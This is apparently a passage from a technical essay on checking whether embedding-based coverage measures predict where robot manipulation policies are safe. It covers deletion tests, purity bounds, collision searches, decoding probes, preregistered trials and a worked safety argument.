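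Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference images show a mug with its handle on the left. With the full dataset, 950 images count as covered, including 96 of those 100. After the developer deletes all the left-handle demonstrations, coverage should fall from 95.0% to about 85.4%. If it only falls to 94.6%, then 92 of the 96 images still count as covered because of demonstrations with other handle directions. The useful number is the share of the gap that the measure detected:

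$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{left-handle images that lose coverage}}{\text{left-handle images covered before}} = \frac{4}{96} \approx 4\%$$

The overall coverage figure hides this failure, since most people would dismiss a change of 0.4 points.

As a control, the developer also needs to delete the same number of demonstrations at random. If this reduces coverage of the left-handle images just as much, the measure is responding to the size of the dataset. The targeted deletion also has to be complete, because at $k = 1$ a single overlooked demonstration can keep many images covered.

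CLIP and DINO stay frozen, so the check takes little more than a new neighbour search. If the developer uses the policy's own encoder, they have to retrain the policy without the deleted demonstrations. Otherwise the encoder has already learned from left handles, and may separate them better than it would if those demonstrations had never been collected.

There seems to be no published test of this kind for a robot coverage measure. DataEval's tutorial does something similar by leaving frogs and horses out of the data, but it tests a count of class labels. Zha and colleagues removed demonstrations and recalculated embedding similarity, but to decide what data to collect.

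If an encoder detects the deletion of one condition from the dataset, that is weak evidence that it would detect the deletion of others. Almost any encoder will probably detect the loss of all the dark kitchens, so the developer should also test conditions that are hard to see, such as a table 5 cm lower. Nobody can delete a condition that was never in the dataset, so the check can't reveal a gap the developer doesn't already know how to describe.

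### Whether neighbours call for the same action

Closeness in an embedding space guarantees a good action only if close inputs have similar correct actions. A developer can measure how often that holds by using the idea of purity from *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022). The paper's method, ProbCover, chooses which images to label for a classifier. The ball of radius $\delta$ around an image is pure if every image inside it has the same label as the image at the centre. The purity $\pi(\delta)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn image has a pure ball.

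They then consider a classifier that gives each new image the label of its nearest labelled example, and prove that

$$\text{error rate} \le (1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

If the classifier gets a covered image wrong, the image's nearest labelled example lies within $\delta$ and has a different label, so the ball around the image is not pure. This can happen for at most a share $1 - \pi(\delta)$ of images. Uncovered images account for the rest of the bound.

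With 95% coverage and 90% purity, the error rate is at most 15%. A larger radius might raise coverage to 99% but lower purity to 60%, which would raise the bound to 41%. A developer who reports only coverage would present that change as an improvement.

For a robot, the correct action takes the place of the label. The ball around a reference input is pure if every demonstration in it has an action within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ (such as 1 cm for a grasp) of an action that would be correct for the reference input. The same proof then bounds how often a robot that copies its nearest demonstration would be off by more than $\varepsilon$. It doesn't bound the errors of a VLA, which can do better or worse than copying.

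The correct actions have to come from outside the embedding. Yehuda and colleagues had few labels, so they estimated purity from k-means clusters of the embeddings and chose the largest radius with an estimated purity of at least 95%. That works for choosing images to label, but it would be circular as a check on the encoder. If the encoder merges left and right handles, they land in the same cluster, and a ball containing both counts as pure. A robotics developer can avoid this by having an operator demonstrate the task on a random sample of the reference inputs.

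The developer should compare only inputs with the same instruction and similar joint readings, and shouldn't count a different grasp as a mismatch if it would also work.

*Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders for a simulated wheeled robot in two ways. The first test measured the correlation between the distance between two images' embeddings and the difference between their control commands. The second predicted each image's commands by averaging those of its ten nearest neighbours. The paper's own encoder learned from images paired with laser-scanner readings, so that scenes with similar obstacle layouts would have similar embeddings. It had a higher correlation than any of the alternatives, in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

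The two tests disagreed about a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The researchers had trained it further on their own data. Neighbours in its embedding space predicted the commands well, but its overall correlation was weak. The table shows how often policies built on three of the encoders reached the goal.

| Frozen encoder | Training scene | New colours | New scenes | New scenes, textured floor |
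| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE, trained further | 90.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 | 82.0% | 42.8% | 37.4% | 15.2% |
| Trained with laser readings | 83.8% | 82.6% | 77.7% | 49.4% |

Purity may have the same problem, because it also depends only on near neighbours. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues suspect that the MAE had learned details specific to their dataset. Their two tests also used scenes that replayed the same routes with a different appearance, which may have made good neighbours easy to find. A developer should therefore measure purity on scenes collected separately from the demonstrations. The overall correlation is not a substitute for purity, because it is computed mostly from distant pairs and a few dangerous collisions would hardly change it.

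### Searching for collisions

Random samples may contain few embedding collisions, so developers should also search for them directly. One method applies the search for CLIP-blind pairs to the robot's own images, looking for pairs that one encoder places within the coverage radius and another places far apart. A person then decides whether the two scenes need different actions. The developer should repeat the search with the encoders' roles swapped, although it will still miss pairs that both encoders place close together.

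Another method needs only one encoder, because it constructs the collision. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to minimise

$$\frac{\|\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\|}{\|\varphi(x)\|}$$

where $x$ is a natural photograph, $x'$ the adjusted image and $\varphi$ the network up to a chosen layer, which stays frozen. They call the result a model metamer, after pairs of colours that look identical to people although the light is physically different. They accept a metamer only if its activations match those of the photograph far better than the activations of two random photographs match each other, and if the network also assigns both images to the same class.

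Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, but little better than guessing with those from the last layers of all ten standard image networks tested. Many of these late-layer metamers looked like noise, although the network still classified them as it did the original photograph. Networks trained without labels had the same problem.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too. Many of these collisions are therefore peculiar to one network, which is encouraging for anyone who checks one encoder with another. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) similarly reports that an image matched to several networks at once could become recognisable even when matched in late layers. But an image recognisable as a mug can still show the handle on the wrong side.

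Metamers are limited evidence about robots because a kitchen camera will never record an image of structured noise. A search for collisions that matter would change the scene instead of the pixels. Let $s$ be a scene in a simulator, $I(s)$ its camera image and $a^*(s)$ the correct action. The developer can search for the scene $s'$ that needs the most different action but still counts as covered by $s$:

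$$\max_{s'} \|a^*(s') - a^*(s)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\bigl(\varphi(I(s)), \varphi(I(s'))\bigr) \le r$$

If the search finds a turned handle within the radius, the developer can set up that scene on a real table and photograph it to confirm the collision.

A search that finds nothing proves little, because it may have stopped too early or gone in the wrong direction. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and, at every depth tested, found images that produced a similar response in the network but differed from the original far more than metamers did. Metamers alone may therefore understate how much an input can change with little effect on an encoder's output.

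### Decoding the scene from the embedding

If the embedding records which way a handle points, a simple model should be able to predict the direction from it. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* to compare nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and the robotics encoder R3M. A simulator supplied the true state of each scene. For each object, they averaged the encoder's features inside a box around it and trained one linear layer to predict the object's position, orientation, size and material. They trained another linear layer on the features averaged over the whole image to predict the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper.

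They then trained policies on each frozen encoder with 50 demonstrations per task and ran 100 trials per task. The correlation between an encoder's decoding score and its policy's success rate averaged 0.75 across four simulated settings, and was between 0.69 and 0.87 in each. The best alternative predictor, the success rate of policies trained on five demonstrations per task, had an average correlation of 0.35. In tests of five of the encoders on two tasks with a real arm, success rates correlated about as strongly with the decoding scores from the simulator.

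With nine encoders, a correlation of 0.75 in one setting is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The results agree across the four settings, which strengthens the evidence, although all four use the same nine encoders. There is also some evidence that the relationship is causal. When Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the scene's state alongside the policy's actions, the success rate rose for all five, for example from 76.7% to 79.5% with DINOv2.

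Dong and colleagues' score ranks encoders but doesn't show which scenes are safe. They rescale the results for each part of the state so that the best of the nine encoders gets 1 and the worst gets 0. An encoder can therefore get the top score for orientation even if all nine are bad at it. Averaging these scores can also obscure the part that matters most for a task. In one of the four settings, orientation alone ranked the encoders more accurately than the full score did. A developer who cares about handles should report the decoding error for handle direction in degrees.

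An encoder can score well on decoding tests and still make a robot's policy worse. Menlo's *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?*, a forum post by a team that develops robot policies, describes an encoder redesigned so that the robot's state influenced what it extracted from the image. The redesigned encoder eventually matched raw image patches on the team's decoding tests. The standard policy succeeded about 90% of the time, a version with a simpler encoder about 85%, and the version with the redesigned encoder only about 54%. When the team replaced the image input entirely with the redesigned encoder's output, the policy never succeeded.

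The post doesn't give the number of trials. A reply notes that the team may have needed to adjust the policy's training settings for the new encoder, and suggests using a linear layer to predict the demonstrator's action from the embedding. If this worked as well as predicting the action from raw patches, the embedding would contain the information and the policy would be failing to use it. Either way, the policy got worse even though the decoding scores had improved.

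The check is most useful for a coverage claim when it fails, because if even a trained model can't recover handle direction from an embedding, distances in that embedding are unlikely to reflect it reliably. If the model succeeds, handle direction may still contribute almost nothing to cosine distance, as with the difference between real objects and look-alikes in CLIP.

### Recording the verdict before the robot trials

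None of these checks shows whether covered scenes are safer for the robot than uncovered ones. To test this, the developer draws test conditions at random from the written operating conditions, marks each as covered or uncovered, and stores the list with the encoder version, the radius and the definition of failure. The robot attempts the conditions only after the list is stored, because a developer who can change the radius after seeing the results can make almost any measure appear to have predicted them.

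Suppose there are 1,000 conditions with one trial each. The measure marks 800 as covered, and the robot fails in 50. The value of the measure depends on where those failures occur:

| Result | Failures among 800 covered | Failures among 200 uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformative measure | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Informative measure | 5 (0.6%) | 45 (22.5%) |

Coverage is 80% and the robot's success rate is 95% in both rows, so those two figures alone can't distinguish the informative measure from the uninformative one. Restricting the robot to the conditions that the informative measure marked as covered would cut its failure rate from 5% to 0.6%. The same restriction with the uninformative measure would rule out a fifth of the conditions without lowering the failure rate. Even with the informative measure, the robot failed in five conditions marked as covered and succeeded in 155 of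 the 200 marked as uncovered.

How many trials the developer needs in covered conditions depends on the claim. If the robot has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 5%, and 300 support a claim of at most about 1%. One failure in 300 raises the second limit to about 1.6%. These limits apply only to the conditions from which the developer drew the sample. Three hundred trials in three kitchens sample only three kitchens, so they don't count as 300 independent trials of how the robot copes with kitchens in general. They provide no limit on the failure rate in a fourth kitchen with a glass table.

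Showing that a coverage measure is useless takes fewer trials. If the robot failed in 5% of trials under covered conditions, 60 such trials would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

Calculations on recorded data can't replace trials on the robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained four kinds of policy for a low-cost arm and compared their errors on held-out demonstrations with their results in real trials. The most common failure was that the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 96% of trials with one version of a diffusion policy and 47% with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. For SmolVLA, the error on held-out demonstrations had almost no relation to how often the arm started moving, but it predicted success well once the arm was moving.

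The researchers then removed the idle moments at the start of the diffusion policy's training demonstrations. Success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, although the error on the policies' own held-out data increased slightly. A coverage figure would probably not reveal this problem either, because images of the resting arm are among the most familiar in the dataset.

The developer should record how and when each trial failed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports both for its datasets. If the arm never starts moving in most of the failures in covered scenes, the developer needs to fix the training, and a different encoder won't help.

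### An embedding fitted to successes and failures

If trials are needed anyway, a developer could use their results to build the embedding. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, do this for an existing policy. They run it under varied conditions, such as different object colours and lighting, and label each run as a success or a failure. A network then turns the camera image and a short text description into a vector of 512 numbers. Besides learning to classify the runs, it learns to minimise

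$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j} \begin{cases} d_{ij} & \text{if runs } i \text{ and } j \text{ had the same outcome} \\ \max(0,\, m - d_{ij}) & \text{if they had different outcomes} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two runs' embeddings. Training pulls runs with the same outcome together and pushes a success and a failure at least $m$ apart. Distance in this space is therefore supposed to mean a difference in what happens to the robot.

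A program trained by reinforcement learning then searches the space for failures. At each point, it uses the outcome of the nearest known run instead of running the robot, and its reward is smaller the further away that run is.

Sagar and colleagues tested the method on 21 variations that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy was between 61% and 80% on four simulated tasks, but those figures are hard to interpret without the failure rate. If the robot failed in 14 of the 21 variations, a method that always predicted failure would score 67%. On a real arm, the method correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, including one it hadn't seen. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

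The embedding also helped to choose training data. Fine-tuning a policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, compared with 85.5% after fine-tuning on all the known failures. This improvement was measured outside the embedding, so it is stronger evidence than the separation of successes and failures within it, which the training objective was designed to produce.

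A small lighting experiment shows how this embedding differs from CLIP or DINO. Sagar and colleagues dimmed a light in four steps. The robot failed at the two brightest levels and succeeded at the other three. The embedding moved by 0.22, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.11, with the largest move between the last failure and the first success. A coverage measure should behave this way, because the radius should be smallest where a small change affects the robot.

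However, RoboMD needs a collection of successes and failures, and its results apply only to the policy that produced them. It can also give false reassurance if a new scene gets nearly the same embedding as a successful run. An assessor should therefore test RoboMD like any other measure, by recording its verdicts and checking them against new trials in conditions that weren't used to train it.

### A model safety argument

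An assessor needs to see how the results of these checks support a particular claim. Suppose an installer photographs each customer's kitchen, and the robot operates only if the coverage measure marks the scene as covered. The developer's claim could be:

> In covered kitchens within the written operating conditions, policy version 12 fails in at most 1% of attempts to put a mug on the shelf, at 95% confidence.

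The main evidence is 300 trials without a failure, each in a covered kitchen drawn at random from the operating conditions. The robot failed much more often in uncovered kitchens, which justifies restricting it to covered ones. The checks on the embedding support the boundary between covered and uncovered kitchens. For example, they show that lowering the table by 5 cm moves a scene outside the radius, that deleting all the left-handle demonstrations removes coverage for left handles, and that neighbours within the radius require the same grasp. A tool qualification would also require these tests, which have known answers.

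The claim rests on assumptions that the developer has to write down, because the trials can't establish them:

- The kitchens in the trials resemble the customers' kitchens.
- The installer's photographs show everything that affects the task. An opaque jug full of water would break this assumption.
- The scene stays much as it was on the day of installation, or the robot repeats the check.
- A failed attempt is a nuisance and not an injury. If a dropped mug could scald somebody, the developer needs a stricter limit, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the policy.

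The argument also has to name the changes that end its validity:

| Change | What the developer repeats |
| --- | --- |
| Policy retrained, separate encoder frozen | Robot trials, and the coverage calculation if the training data changed |
| Policy retrained, coverage measured with its own encoder | All the checks |
| New encoder, layer, image cropping or radius | All the checks, with new trials because the old outcomes are already known |
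| New camera or camera position | All the checks |
| New objects, tasks or wider operating conditions | All the checks, for the added conditions |
| Failure in a covered kitchen | A search for the collision, then new trials after the repair |

A retrained policy needs new trials on the robot even when the retraining was minor. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, two diffusion policies trained with a running average of the network's weights started moving in 12 of 20 trials, while their counterparts without the averaging started in 2 of 20, even though their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by at most 1.5%. The cause may have been the averaging or chance differences between training runs. In either case, 300 trials of version 12 of a policy would not prove that version 13 moves at all.
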